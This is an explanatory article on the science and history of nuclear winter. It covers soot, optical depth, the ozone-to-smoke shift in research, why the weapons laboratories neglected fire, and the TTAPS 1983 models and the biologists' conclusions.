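# Nuclear Winter and the Entry of Atmospheric Scientists into Nuclear Strategy

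## Background: smoke, sunlight and the experts on nuclear war

Nuclear winter is a severe, lasting cooling and darkening of the Earth's surface that smoke from the fires of a nuclear war could cause. The phrase entered public use in 1983, when Richard Turco, Owen Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan, soon known by their initials as TTAPS, calculated that a war between the United States and the Soviet Union could freeze the interiors of the northern continents for months. Until then, officials had thought mostly about damage near the explosions. If the TTAPS group was right, people in countries that no missile had hit could starve, and an attacker could ruin itself even if its enemy never fired back. The group were atmospheric and planetary scientists, and many of the weapons physicists and strategists who had worked on nuclear war for decades doubted their calculations,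 the political lessons Sagan drew from them, or both. Scouras, Ice and Proper (2024) found in *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* that research all but stopped after the Cold War and picked up again only in 2007. The size of the effect is still disputed.

### From explosion to harvest

A chain of separate physical steps links nuclear weapons to failed crops. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress ordered, follows these steps in sequence. Each step adds uncertainty, so a forecast of famine is always less certain than the forecast of smoke it depends on.

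The chain begins with how the war is fought, including the number of warheads that explode, their yields, their height above the ground, what lies beneath them and the season. Yield is the energy of an explosion, measured in kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT) or megatons (Mt, millions of tons). The Hiroshima bomb yielded about 15 kilotons. Physicists cannot calculate how much of an arsenal two governments would use. Some earlier analysts assumed all of it, while the National Academies think about half is more likely.

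A nuclear fireball gives off a flash of heat that can ignite material kilometres away. The blast wave that follows blows out some flames but also wrecks buildings and starts new fires in the rubble. Ordinary wildfires spread from one or a few points, but Pittock, Ackerman and colleagues (1986) explain in *Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War Volume I* that a single nuclear detonation can ignite tens or hundreds of square kilometres of forest and grass at once. In light winds, over flat ground with plenty to burn, the separate fires may merge into a firestorm, a mass fire with a single central column of rising air that draws wind in from all sides. The inward wind limits the fire's spread, but everything burnable inside it burns, and the column carries smoke much higher than scattered fires would.

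How much smoke rises depends first on fuel loading, the mass of burnable material per unit of ground area. Nobody has good measurements of this for cities, so modellers often infer it from population. In *Environmental consequences of nuclear war*, Toon, Robock and Turco (2008) assumed about 11 tonnes of burnable material per resident. They also assumed that each kilogram burned would leave about 16 grams of soot in the air, after rain from the fire's own clouds had washed out a fifth. Soot, or black carbon, is the dark, light-absorbing part of smoke, and it causes most of the cooling. With those figures, a fire the size of Hiroshima's, 13 square kilometres, in a district with 10,000 residents per square kilometre would send up about 25,000 tonnes of soot. Climate scientists measure soot in teragrams (Tg), or millions of tonnes, and about 200 such fires would produce 5 Tg. This estimate is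 for fires that burn all the fuel in their path, and researchers still disagree sharply about how much soot would reach the upper air.

Fires also differ in the kind of smoke they make. Scouras and colleagues note that intense fires tend to give off less smoke, but that their smoke contains more soot and absorbs light better. Two wars that burned the same tonnage of fuel could therefore affect the climate rather differently.

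How long soot stays in the atmosphere depends on how high it rises. In the troposphere, the lowest layer, rain and snow wash particles out within days or weeks. Particles can stay for years in the stratosphere, the next layer up, because it has almost no rain and its air grows warmer with height. Warm air on top of cooler air resists mixing. The heat of a large fire may carry some smoke directly into the stratosphere. The rest may get there by self-lofting, in which sunlight heats the dark smoke, the smoke heats the air around it, and the warmed air rises. Volcanic particles get little of this lift because they mostly scatter light instead of absorbing it.

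In *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts* (2007), Robock, Oman and colleagues simulated 5 Tg of soot and reported an "e-folding time", the time in which the mass aloft falls to about 37% of its initial value, of six years. The equivalent is one year for typical volcanic particles and one week for particles in the lower atmosphere. At these rates, about 60% of the soot would remain in the air after three years, compared with about 5% of the volcanic particles. Other models give different results for the same 5 Tg of soot, and the National Academies list stratospheric lifetimes from two or three years to about eight.

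Winds then carry soot from northern mid-latitudes around the hemisphere within several months. The soot builds up more slowly south of the equator. Countries far from the fighting end up under the same thin layer of soot as the combatants.

The veil cools the ground because soot absorbs sunlight but lets most infrared radiation escape. Greenhouse gases let sunlight through to warm the surface and hold back part of the infrared that the surface sends up, so Barbara Levi, in *Physics Today* in 1985, called the effect of soot an "inverse greenhouse effect". Much of soot's behaviour is due to the size of its particles. Robock and his co-workers gave theirs a radius of 0.1 micrometres, not far below the wavelengths of visible light. The Earth's infrared has wavelengths of roughly 4 to 30 micrometres and interacts only weakly with particles that small. The smoke therefore absorbs the sun's energy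 kilometres above the ground, which keeps losing heat that sunlight no longer replaces.

For simplicity, some early modellers treated smoke as wholly transparent to infrared. Their results depended a good deal on how black the smoke was. Thompson and colleagues (1987) cite a calculation in which smoke that absorbed half the light it intercepted cooled mid-latitude land about 5°C more than smoke that absorbed 30%.

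Land cools within days because soil stores little heat. The oceans cool slowly and may stay cold for decades after the smoke has gone. Snow and ice spread over the colder ground and reflect more sunlight, which adds to the cooling. Less water evaporates from a colder surface, so less rain falls. Crops suffer from the dimmer light and the drought, but frost can do the worst damage. Grain needs a minimum number of frost-free days to ripen, and cooling can shorten the season below that minimum even when the yearly average temperature drops only modestly.

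### How much light soot blocks

Optical depth is a measure of how strongly a layer blocks light. For soot spread evenly over an area,

optical depth = absorption per gram × mass of soot ÷ area

and the share of a vertical beam that gets through is e (about 2.718) raised to the power of minus the optical depth. Each added unit of depth cuts the direct beam to about 37% of what it was.

This illustration uses a round value of 5 square metres per gram, which lies between two values that climate modellers have used. Robock, Oman and colleagues used 6.2 for the fairly pure smoke of burning cities. Robock, Oman and Stenchikov (2007), in *Nuclear winter revisited with a modern climate model and current nuclear arsenals*, used 2.0 for a paler mixture of soot, other smoke and dust. Spreading 150 Tg (1.5 × 10¹⁴ grams) over the Northern Hemisphere, which has an area of about 2.55 × 10¹⁴ square metres,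 gives an optical depth of 5 × 1.5 ÷ 2.55, or about 2.9, and lets through about 5% of the direct light. Spreading 5 Tg over the whole globe, which is twice the area, gives a depth of about 0.05 and lets through 95%.

| Soot and area | Absorption (m² per gram) | Optical depth | Direct light left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 Tg, Northern Hemisphere | 2.0 | 1.2 | 31% |
| 150 Tg, Northern Hemisphere | 5 | 2.9 | 5% |
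| 150 Tg, Northern Hemisphere | 6.2 | 3.6 | 3% |
| 5 Tg, whole globe | 2.0 | 0.02 | 98% |
| 5 Tg, whole globe | 5 | 0.05 | 95% |
| 5 Tg, whole globe | 6.2 | 0.06 | 94% |

These estimates could be too high or too low. They assume the sun is directly overhead. When it is 30 degrees above the horizon, its light passes through twice as much smoke, and the 5% falls to about 0.3%. But real smoke is patchy, and some of the light that particles scatter still reaches the ground. A depth of 3 is still a severe case. In *Global atmospheric effects of massive smoke injections from a nuclear war*, Covey, Schneider and Thompson (1984) used a general circulation model, a three-dimensional computer model of the world's winds, temperature and rain, to simulate smoke of that absorption depth staying over the northern mid-latitudes for one to three weeks. In the model, temperatures in continental interiors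 could drop well below freezing within days in any season.

Even a 5 percent loss of sunlight is a large disturbance if it lasts. The National Academies found that, for amounts up to about 5 teragrams, each teragram of soot removes about 2.7 watts of sunlight per square metre of the Earth's surface, averaged over the second year. Five teragrams would therefore remove 13 or 14 watts per square metre. After the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines, the loss peaked at about 4 watts per square metre.

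With much larger amounts of soot, the loss of light is no longer proportional to the soot, because there is little light left to remove. Doubling 150 Tg to 300 Tg would reduce the direct beam in the example from 5% to 0.3%, but the ground would already be dark at 150 Tg. An estimate of the soot from a superpower war can therefore be wrong by a wide margin without changing the predicted outcome much. For a small war, the loss of light is almost proportional to the soot, so an error of the same size could determine whether a significant climatic effect is predicted at all.

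### Who spoke for nuclear war around 1980

American nuclear policy rested on deterrence, preventing an attack by threatening unacceptable retaliation. The threat is credible only if enough weapons survive to carry it out. Strategists therefore worried above all about a first strike, an attack meant to destroy the other side's nuclear forces before it can use them. They also distinguished attacks on military forces ("counterforce") from attacks on cities and the economy ("countervalue"), and some hoped that a counterforce war might stay limited.

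The separation is less clear in practice because military and economic targets usually lie in or near cities, as Toon and colleagues point out. They describe a study from the late 1980s in which Brian Bush, Richard Small and others imagined a Soviet attack with 500-kiloton weapons on 3,030 American bases, refineries, harbours and fuel stores. Cities were not on the target list, but the attack would still have destroyed half of the country's urban area.

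The laboratories that designed the weapons, Los Alamos in New Mexico and Livermore in California, held most of the knowledge about them. The Defense Nuclear Agency, a Pentagon body descended from the wartime Manhattan Project, tested weapon effects and paid for much of the research on what explosions do to silos, ships and electronics. Military planners used such findings to draw up target lists. The strategists worked in government or at research institutes, most famously the RAND Corporation in California, which grew out of an Air Force project at the end of the Second World War. Many were economists, mathematicians or political scientists, and they moved back and forth between RAND and the Pentagon. Much of the work was secret, including the war plans, though the public could buy the government's handbook, *The Effects of Nuclear Weapons*.

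These institutions knew much more about blast than about fire. Lynn Eden, in *Whole World on Fire* (2003), traces the gap to the US Air Force's doctrine of precision bombing. Airmen who meant to destroy a particular factory needed to know what force would bring it down, and after 1945 their successors asked much the same question about nuclear weapons, even though fire had done enormous damage at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Blast was also easier to plan with because it follows every explosion, whereas fire depends on the weather and a building's contents. War plans counted blast damage but not fire damage. Cunningham (2005), in a review of the book, repeats the physicist Theodore Postol's remark that at the weapons tests of the early 1950s everything had burned down, and the observers were worrying about whether a nail had come out of a wall.

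The physicist Peter Zimmerman, who had made his own study of weapon effects and targeting in 1980, reviewed Eden's book harshly and took it to allege a conspiracy. Lewis (2005), in *Book Review on Fire*, replied that Eden had provided useful and verifiable history about the development of US targeting. Lewis is more convincing, because Eden's explanation doesn't require a conspiracy. Organisations that have become good at solving one problem keep refining their solution, and they hire experts and collect data that fit it. Nuclear tests would not have corrected this habit either, because the United States exploded its weapons over desert and coral atolls, where there were no cities to burn.

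Fallout, the radioactive debris that comes down after an explosion, received far more attention than smoke. Local fallout determines who has to take shelter and for how long, so commanders and civil defence officials needed forecasts of it. Public alarm about fallout from tests also led to the 1963 treaty in which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain gave up testing in the atmosphere, in space and underwater.

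When officials did consider the whole planet, they looked at dust and ozone. *Worldwide Effects of Nuclear War*, a booklet issued by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in the mid-1970s, expressed doubt that the dust from a 10,000 Mt war would by itself cause major changes in climate, because great volcanic eruptions had thrown dust into the stratosphere without catastrophic results. It treated damage to the ozone layer as a greater concern. The comparison with volcanoes was reasonable for dust but not for soot, which absorbs far more light per gram and can rise after it leaves the fire.

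The weapons laboratories employed people who could have studied the question. Michael MacCracken, a member of Livermore's division for atmospheric and geophysical sciences, later projected in *Nuclear War Preliminary Estimates of the Climatic Effects of a Nuclear Exchange* that wartime fires could raise the amount of light-absorbing carbon in the hemisphere's air by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Weapons scientists had considered atmospheric effects since the Manhattan Project, when Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion might ignite the nitrogen in the air. Later researchers studied fallout, ozone, dust and the electromagnetic pulse that can disable electronics. According to Scouras and colleagues, nobody investigated the smoke from the fires of a large nuclear war until Paul Crutzen and John Birks in 1982.

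## How atmospheric scientists came to study nuclear war, 1971–1982

Paul Crutzen and John Birks came to study the smoke from nuclear war through a question about ozone. In 1981 the editors of *Ambio*, the environmental journal of the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, asked Crutzen, a Dutch atmospheric chemist, what a nuclear war would do to the ozone layer. He was a good choice because he had played a leading part in a dispute about aircraft and ozone ten years earlier. He took up the question with Birks, an American chemist. The TTAPS group's earlier work was even further from the subject, covering dust storms on Mars and the extinction of the dinosaurs.

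### From aircraft exhaust to fireballs

In 1971 Crutzen and the American chemist Harold Johnston were warning that supersonic airliners might damage the ozone layer, the part of the stratosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. The aircraft would cruise in the stratosphere and emit nitrogen oxides. Martin (1988) recounts in *Nuclear winter* that Crutzen's doctoral research had already shown how strongly these gases regulate ozone. A molecule of nitric oxide takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule and becomes nitrogen dioxide. The nitrogen dioxide then gives that atom to a free oxygen atom, forming ordinary oxygen and turning back into nitric oxide. The nitric oxide can repeat this cycle many times, so a small amount can destroy a lot of ozone.

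Nuclear fireballs also make nitric oxide. They heat the air until its nitrogen and oxygen molecules break apart, and some of the atoms recombine as nitric oxide, about 5,000 tonnes for each megaton of yield. Scientists first studied this to defend the aircraft. The United States and the Soviet Union had tested very large bombs in the atmosphere until 1962, including a Soviet device of about 58 Mt in October 1961. If those tests had not noticeably thinned the ozone layer, perhaps nitric oxide from airliners would not either. Researchers argued over the test record for a couple of years before a few of them asked what exploding a whole arsenal would do.

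The National Academies' *Evolution of Knowledge About Long-Term Nuclear Effects*, a short history published in 1985, picks out two papers. In 1973 Foley and Ruderman pointed out that megaton explosions would carry nitrogen oxides into the stratosphere. A year later Hampson suggested that a full-scale war between the superpowers could destroy nearly all the ozone and expose the Earth to strong ultraviolet light for a year or more.

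The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the matter in April 1974, according to the agency's booklet *Worldwide Effects of Nuclear War*. The Academy's panel reported in 1975. It estimated that a war of 10,000 Mt would remove 30 to 70 percent of the ozone over the Northern Hemisphere. The panel was as unworried about climate as the agency was in its booklet, and expected the dust to cool the Earth no more than the Indonesian volcano Krakatau had in 1883. The panel wrote that the effects "would probably lie within normal global climatic variability" (quoted in American Institute of Physics, *Wintry Doom*, 2022), but added that it could not rule out more dramatic changes.

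The forecast of ozone loss depended on large bombs. A bigger explosion makes a hotter, more buoyant cloud that rises higher, and nitric oxide does the most harm at heights where ozone is plentiful. During the 1970s both superpowers were replacing single warheads of several megatons with larger numbers of smaller ones, whose clouds would not rise as high. In 1979 *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, linked the danger specifically to "a large number of high-yield nuclear weapons". The National Academies later calculated that in a 6,500 Mt war fought with the newer arsenals, about two-fifths of the nitric oxide would stay below 12 kilometres and the greatest ozone loss would be 17 percent.

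The public heard about the threat to ozone around the time specialists were becoming less worried about it. The journalist Jonathan Schell argued in a *New Yorker* series, which became the book *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), that nuclear war could end human life, mainly by destroying the ozone layer. Martin observes that the basis for this claim had largely gone by then. Anyone inclined to distrust scientists' warnings of global ruin could now point to a recent one that had weakened on closer study. But through the ozone work, a group of chemists, including Crutzen, had learned how to calculate what a nuclear war would do to the upper atmosphere.

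### Dust from Mars and from an asteroid

When the American spacecraft Mariner 9 reached Mars in November 1971, a dust storm covered the whole planet. The dust was absorbing sunlight high above the surface, which warmed the air and cooled the ground. James Pollack and Brian Toon, who had both been doctoral students of Carl Sagan, began to calculate how dust produces such effects. According to the American Institute of Physics, this led them to work with Sagan on how haze from volcanic eruptions affects the Earth's climate. They could check their calculations for volcanoes, unlike those for Mars, against temperatures that weather stations had recorded after several large eruptions.

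A third kind of dust entered the discussion in 1980. The physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter, a geologist, and two colleagues had studied a thin layer of clay between rocks from the last age of the dinosaurs and rocks from the age that followed. The clay held far more iridium than they expected. Iridium is rare in the Earth's crust but more common in meteorites. They proposed that an asteroid had struck the Earth about 65 million years ago and thrown up enough dust to block the sun, so that plants stopped growing and the animals that depended on them starved.

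The Alvarez hypothesis focused on the darkness a dust cloud would cause, and climate scientists soon pointed out that the cloud would also cause cold. When Luis Alvarez lectured on the idea in 1979, Stephen Schneider remarked from the audience that such a cloud would cool the land sharply but briefly. Toon, Pollack, Thomas Ackerman, Richard Turco and others went on to model the dust cloud in detail. In a 1983 paper, Pollack and his co-workers calculated that it could have cooled the continents by up to 40°C for as long as a year.

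These calculations were easy to apply to war. Turco and his colleagues had a computer model of a hazy atmosphere. Its inputs were the amount of material in a cloud, the cloud's altitude, the size of the particles and how they absorbed and scattered light, and these could describe a cloud from an asteroid, a volcano or a bomb. The group could therefore begin studying nuclear war without first learning much about nuclear weapons. This saved a lot of time, but it was also a weakness that weapons specialists would later attack.

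Others had noticed that the dust from an asteroid impact resembled the dust from a nuclear war. In March 1981 William Moran started discussions and rough calculations at the National Research Council, which carries out studies for the Academy. A panel met that December and again in April 1982 to consider nuclear dust. Its members did not yet know about Crutzen and Birks's work.

### Twilight at noon

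*Ambio* gave all the contributors to its special issue the same imaginary war. It began on a weekday in early June 1985, and the two sides used 14,741 warheads with a total yield of 5,742 Mt, almost all of it in the Northern Hemisphere. The average warhead yielded about 0.4 Mt. When Crutzen and Birks ran their ozone model on this war, they found no significant loss of stratospheric ozone, for the reason already given.

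That answered the editors' question, but Crutzen was also thinking about smoke. He had recently collected smoke from burning forests in Brazil to find out how much carbon dioxide land clearing released. When he read the Academy's 1975 report, it worried him that the panel had concentrated on dust and had not fully accounted for the smoke from burning forests and industrial centres. In 1950, smoke from a forest fire in western Canada had crossed the continent and kept Washington several degrees cooler than forecasters had predicted.

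Crutzen and Birks published their estimate in June 1982 as *The Atmosphere after a Nuclear War: Twilight at Noon*. They assumed, from records of past forest fires, that one million square kilometres of forest would burn, an area about as large as Denmark, Norway and Sweden together. These fires would give off 200 to 400 million tonnes of smoke particles. They also expected cities, cropland and at least 1.5 billion tonnes of stored fossil fuels, mostly oil and gas, to burn.

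Only part of this smoke would be in the air at once. If the forests burned over two months and each particle stayed up for five to ten days before rain removed it, between about 17 and 67 million tonnes would be aloft at any time. Spread across half of the Northern Hemisphere, that is roughly 0.1 to 0.5 grams above every square metre. Crutzen and Birks concluded that the smoke would cut noon sunlight in summer by a factor of between 2 and 150 (an optical depth of about 0.7 to 5). A factor of 2 would make the day no darker than an ordinary cloudy one, while a factor of 150 would let less than 1 percent of the light reach the ground. They thought that many weeks of darkness would make farming in the Northern Hemisphere virtually impossible if the war came in the growing season.

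These figures cover all smoke, most of it much paler than soot, so they are not comparable with the teragrams of soot in later studies.

Crutzen and Birks based their case on the loss of light, much as the Alvarez case did, and did not calculate how much the Earth would cool. Scouras and colleagues state that the paper did not address a fall in temperature at all. The American Institute of Physics credits Crutzen with concluding that a war could bring a "frozen twilight", but this attributes later results to the paper. Crutzen and Birks gave more attention to what would follow when the smoke thinned. The fires would also release nitrogen oxides, hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide into the lowest 10 or 12 kilometres of the atmosphere, as SCOPE, an international scientific committee on the environment, noted in its later review. In sunlight these gases form smog containing ozone, which protects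 plants when it is high in the stratosphere but poisons them near the ground.

Reporting to Congress for the Pentagon, Weinberger (1985), in *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate*, wrote that later studies of hypothetical attacks had found much smaller burned areas and much less smoke than the forest estimate. As Secretary of Defense, he had an interest in playing down the danger, but he also credited Crutzen and Birks with the insight that prompted the later work. Crutzen, Galbally and Bruhl (1984), in *Atmospheric Effects From Post-Nuclear Fires*, counted the fuel in cities and industrial centres as well as in forests, fields and grassland, and found that a war could produce more than 100 million tonnes of black smoke. Crutzen and Birks were therefore right to take smoke seriously, though they were probably wrong about its main source.

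A draft was circulating in early 1982 and reached the Academy's dust panel in time for its April meeting. Turco had come to present preliminary results on nuclear dust that he had produced with Toon, Pollack and Ackerman. He and Eric Jones, a scientist from Los Alamos, also told the panel about the work on smoke. The National Academies record that the panel immediately saw the importance of the smoke work. On 20 April, Moran wrote to Frank Press, the chairman of the National Research Council, that there was now enough scientific data for a thorough study. Turco and his colleagues then added smoke to their model, which could calculate how a loss of sunlight would change temperature.

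### Why the weapons laboratories had not raised it

Government scientists had been thinking about bombs and climate for nearly thirty years by then. *Stratospheric science and the Cold War* (Dörries, 2018) describes secret projects of the 1950s in which the meteorologist Harry Wexler worked with John von Neumann, Edward Teller and other scientists on the global consequences of nuclear explosions. They had few measurements, so they used the eruption of Krakatau for comparison. In 1955 von Neumann estimated that the largest explosions matched one Krakatau, and that it would take a hundred Krakataus over ten or twenty years to bring back the last ice age. An unpublicized Weather Bureau study of 1956 called it conceivable that a war could raise enough dust to start a new ice age.

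More studies followed in the 1960s. Batten examined the climatic effects of dust for RAND in 1966, and Teller later referred to similar work at Livermore. Ayres, at the Hudson Institute, a research organisation in New York State, wrote a broad survey in 1965 that covered fires as well as blast and fallout. He thought very severe effects were possible but could not assemble the data to make a convincing case. A few reports of those years mentioned in passing that smoke might affect the climate, but nobody calculated how much.

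One explanation for this is that the institutions were focused on other questions. Martin suggests that the military cared most about immediate effects, since those decide battles and make threats credible, and that its scientists were less free to discuss their results openly. The National Academies add that strategists debated into the early 1960s whether to base their plans on blast or fire and settled on blast, which agrees with Eden's account. Planners who did not count fire damage had little reason to study the smoke.

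The other explanation is that nobody knew enough about smoke. The National Academies say the early studies lacked critical data and relied on assumptions that had seemed reasonable at the time. Measurements of soot and similar particles improved a great deal after 1975, partly through fieldwork like Crutzen's in Brazil. Another point in favour of this explanation is that the Academy's 1975 panel also missed the importance of smoke, even though it was not a weapons laboratory and had been asked specifically about worldwide effects.

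Ignorance does not fully explain why the laboratories neglected smoke. Crutzen and Birks needed only quick calculations to see that smoke might block much of the sunlight, and some outsiders had raised the possibility without any new data. The biologists Paul and Anne Ehrlich speculated about both smoke and dust in 1970, and in 1977 Paul Ehrlich and others criticised the Academy's report for omitting the firestorms that a war could start. Poor data would have made any estimate in 1965 or 1975 very uncertain, but the laboratories had the money and computers to make one, and they neither did so nor commissioned measurements to improve one. Their focus on blast explains this better, as does the habit, shared by civilian scientists, of treating nuclear war like a volcanic eruption.

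There is no good evidence that the weapons laboratories knew about the effect and hid it. In April 1982, a Los Alamos scientist helped Turco bring the smoke problem to the Academy's panel, though weapons laboratories and universities have since tended to take opposite sides, according to the Arms Control Association's *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*

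## The TTAPS study of 1983

Once Turco and his colleagues had added smoke to their model, they could estimate how cold the ground would get, which Crutzen and Birks had not attempted. Turco, Toon and colleagues published *Nuclear Winter: Global Consequences of Multiple Nuclear Explosions* in *Science* on 23 December 1983. They reported that in many simulated wars of several thousand megatons, daylight could fall to a few percent of normal and land temperatures to between minus 15 and minus 25°C. They called the figures imprecise because wars can take many forms and several physical quantities were uncertain, but they judged the most probable effects to be serious. Turco, who worked at R&D Associates, coined the phrase "nuclear winter", according to *Atmospheric calculations suggest a nuclear winter* in *Physics Today*.

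The calculation had three stages. The group first chose a war scenario and estimated how much smoke and dust the war would raise. They then used one model to follow the particles as they clumped together, sank and were washed out by rain. They used another to calculate how much sunlight the remaining particles would absorb and how the temperature at each height would respond.

### The wars and what they burned

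The group modeled several dozen nuclear wars. Sagan (1983) described five of them in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, an article in *Foreign Affairs*. The main one, the baseline, had 10,400 explosions with a total yield of 5,000 Mt, a little over a third of the 13,000 Mt that Sagan counted in the American and Soviet arsenals. Explosions at ground level accounted for 57 percent of the yield, and a fifth of the yield fell on cities or industry.

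Ground-level explosions mainly raise dust. An attacker needs them, or very low airbursts, to destroy missile silos and buried command posts. The fireball vaporises, melts and pulverises the soil beneath it. The group usually assumed that each megaton would lift 25,000 tons of very fine dust into the upper atmosphere. Explosions higher up raise little dust but light fires over a wide area.

The group estimated the smoke from a city by multiplying together the area burned, the fuel per square metre, and the share of that fuel that would rise as smoke. In the baseline war, 12,000 square kilometres of inner cities burned, with 100 kilograms of fuel per square metre, and 1.1 percent of the fuel became smoke, or about 13 million tonnes. The fires also burned 230,000 square kilometres of suburbs, which held only 15 kilograms of fuel per square metre, but 3.6 percent of that fuel became smoke, or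 about 124 million tonnes. Suburbs therefore produced about nine-tenths of the city smoke. Forest fires and other sources brought the total to about 225 million tonnes. Like Crutzen and Birks's totals, this figure covers all smoke, not only soot.

The case that surprised the TTAPS group most was an attack of only 100 Mt, less than 1 percent of the arsenals. It used 1,000 bombs of 100 kilotons each, all on city centres, and burned about 25,000 square kilometres. The group assumed that these areas held 200 kilograms of fuel per square metre, twice the baseline figure for inner cities, and that 2.6 percent of it would rise as smoke. This produced about 130 million tonnes, nearly as much city smoke as in a war with fifty times the yield.

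With the baseline fuel figures for inner cities, the same 25,000 square kilometres would have produced only about 28 million tonnes of smoke. The group defended the difference by calling the baseline's 1.1 percent conservative. It may have been, but the two wars still differ in their assumptions about fire as well as in their targets.

### From particles to temperature

The particle model began with the smoke and dust already spread evenly over the Northern Hemisphere. It divided the atmosphere into layers and calculated how the number of particles of each size in each layer changed over time. Size matters because small particles collide and stick together, and the larger clumps block less light per gram and settle faster. In the model, rain removed smoke throughout the troposphere, so most of the smoke that started there disappeared within weeks or months. Dust in the stratosphere stayed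 longer.

The third model calculated how much sunlight the remaining particles would absorb or scatter in each layer of the atmosphere at each moment. It also accounted for the infrared radiation that smoke and dust absorb, which slightly offsets the cooling.

Specialists call such a model radiative-convective. Normally, sunlight heats the ground, the ground heats the air above it, and the warmed air rises and mixes with the air higher up. This mixing, called convection, links the temperature of the ground to that of the lower atmosphere. When smoke absorbs the sunlight several kilometres up, warm air sits above cold air and the mixing stops, so the ground can freeze beneath smoky air that is much hotter than before.

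The three cases that mattered most in the later debate came out as follows.

| Case | Explosions | Smoke and dust | Optical depth | Daylight left | Lowest land temperature | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 5,000 Mt | 10,400 | 225 Tg of smoke, plus dust | about 3 (smoke only) | a few percent | about −23°C | below freezing for months; normal daylight after a year or more |
| City attack, 100 Mt | 1,000 | 130 Tg of smoke | above 2 for weeks | a few percent | about −20°C | below freezing for months; near normal within 300 days |
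| "Severe" war, 10,000 Mt | 16,160 | three times the baseline share of inner-city fuel becomes smoke; six times the usual dust per megaton | about 7 | 0.1 percent | below −40°C | still cold after 300 days; normal daylight after a year or more |

The depth of 7 for the severe war is a rough conversion from the loss of daylight, using the formula for a vertical beam. The word "severe" refers to the assumptions. In the cases Sagan labelled "nominal", the group used the values it thought most probable for quantities such as the amount of dust per megaton. In the "severe" cases, it used worse values that it still found plausible.

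In the baseline war, the land cooled by about 36°C, from the model's starting average of about 13°C for all latitudes and seasons to a low of minus 23°C. People often misread minus 23°C as the size of the drop, which would imply a low of about minus 10°C. By comparison, Sagan put the cooling of a typical ice age at about 10°C. The 1815 eruption of Tambora in Indonesia cooled the world by only about 1°C, and hard freezes the next year led Europeans and Americans to call 1816 the year without a summer.

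The model could produce severe cooling without any smoke. In one of Sagan's five cases, the attacker used 3,000 Mt against military targets only, and the group assumed that nothing caught fire. The dust still cooled the land by roughly as much as an ice age, though only for months. Sagan called this case highly conservative because real attacks on bases and silos would start many fires.

### What one column of air leaves out

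The one-dimensional model represented the whole Northern Hemisphere as a single column of air, in which conditions varied only with height. The group could place land or ocean under the column, but not both, and used the average strength of sunlight over the year.

The calculation omitted the winds that blow between sea and land. The oceans in it cooled by only a few degrees, so air warmed by the sea would move inland and slow the cooling there, most of all near the coast. The group knew this and made a rough correction, estimating that the temperature drop might be about 30 percent smaller in continental interiors and 70 percent smaller along coastlines. Applied to the baseline war, those corrections give a low of about minus 12°C inland and about 2°C on the coast, both averaged over the year. Such cold inland would still destroy a summer's crops, but the coastal figure is much milder than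 the Arctic conditions that many readers took from the paper.

Because the model used average sunlight, it also left out the seasons and predicted the same cooling for a war in January as for one in July. A January war would cool the land less, because the northern sun is weak then and smoke would have less sunlight to block.

The TTAPS group spread the smoke evenly from the start, and their model did not let it thin out in one place and gather in another. Real smoke would begin as separate plumes, with gaps that let sunlight through, and weather systems might carry some of it to places where rain would remove it sooner.

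Other simplifications made the forecast too mild. Sagan pointed out that the upper troposphere might be very dry after a war, so smoke there would last longer than it did in the model. Heated smoke above a cold surface would also create a stable layer in which particles sink slowly, much as they do in the stratosphere. He thought the worst of the cold might then last more than a year. The TTAPS model could not test this because its particles did not respond to the heating they caused.

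Nobody could tell from the one-dimensional model whether the errors cancelled out. Sagan wrote that a three-dimensional calculation would be helpful, and groups that ran one soon found less cooling than TTAPS had.

### The biologists' paper and human extinction

The same issue of *Science* carried a second paper, *Long-Term Biological Consequences of Nuclear War*, by Paul Ehrlich and 19 other scientists, including Sagan (Ehrlich et al., 1983). The paper examined how the cold and darkness would affect living things, using the severe 10,000 Mt war as its main case instead of the baseline.

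That choice made a large difference to plants. At a few percent of normal daylight, as in the baseline, many plants are near the compensation point, where photosynthesis makes only as much sugar as the plant uses to stay alive. At 0.1 percent, as in the severe war, they cannot photosynthesise at all.

Cold would do more damage to farming than darkness. Sagan, who summarised the biology in *Foreign Affairs*, cited an estimate by David Pimentel and Mark Sorrells that a fall of 12 to 15°C would by itself end wheat and maize production in the United States, even with farms and machinery intact. Countries that were not bombed would lose their food imports. Japan imported three-quarters of its food, and most exported grain grows in the northern mid-latitudes. A typical city held about a week's food. Stored grain might in principle feed the survivors for over a year, but Sagan doubted that anyone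 could distribute it in the cold without transport or civil order.

Radiation would weaken the survivors further. The TTAPS paper estimated that people far from any target in the northern mid-latitudes would receive an average of up to 50 rads (an older unit of absorbed radiation) from fallout outside the body in the baseline war, and probably at least as much again from radioactive material inside it. Sagan put the lethal dose for a healthy adult at about 450 rads with good medical care, and at 350 or less after a war. A combined dose of 100 rads would not kill most people, but it would damage their bone marrow and make infections more dangerous. After the smoke cleared, more ultraviolet light would reach the ground through a thinner ozone layer.

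The biologists worried most about how cold, darkness, toxic smoke and radiation would combine. Two-thirds of all species live within 25 degrees of the equator, where temperatures change little over the year and organisms have little tolerance for cold. Darkness could kill the floating algae at the base of the ocean's food chain. No one had studied the combined effects of these stresses, even in an aquarium.

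Ehrlich and colleagues concluded from this that a large fraction of the Earth's species might die out, that the human population might fall to prehistoric levels or below, and that "extinction of the human species itself cannot be excluded". They presented these conclusions as the consensus of the scientists who had met to discuss the biological effects.

This wording commits the biologists to very little, because they said only that nobody could exclude the outcome and gave no probability for it. Their conclusion also depended on large amounts of smoke crossing the equator, since people in Australia, Argentina or southern Africa would not face the same cold otherwise. The TTAPS paper argued that the heated smoke might speed up that crossing, but its model had no winds and could not show how much would arrive. The argument that mass starvation would follow was much stronger, since a failed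 northern harvest and the end of the grain trade would be enough to cause it.

### How the work was reviewed

The group circulated a draft in the spring of 1983 and presented it to a closed meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 22 to 26 April. Almost 100 scientists took part, according to Sagan. He wrote that half a dozen calculations by other scientists had confirmed the findings by the end of the year.

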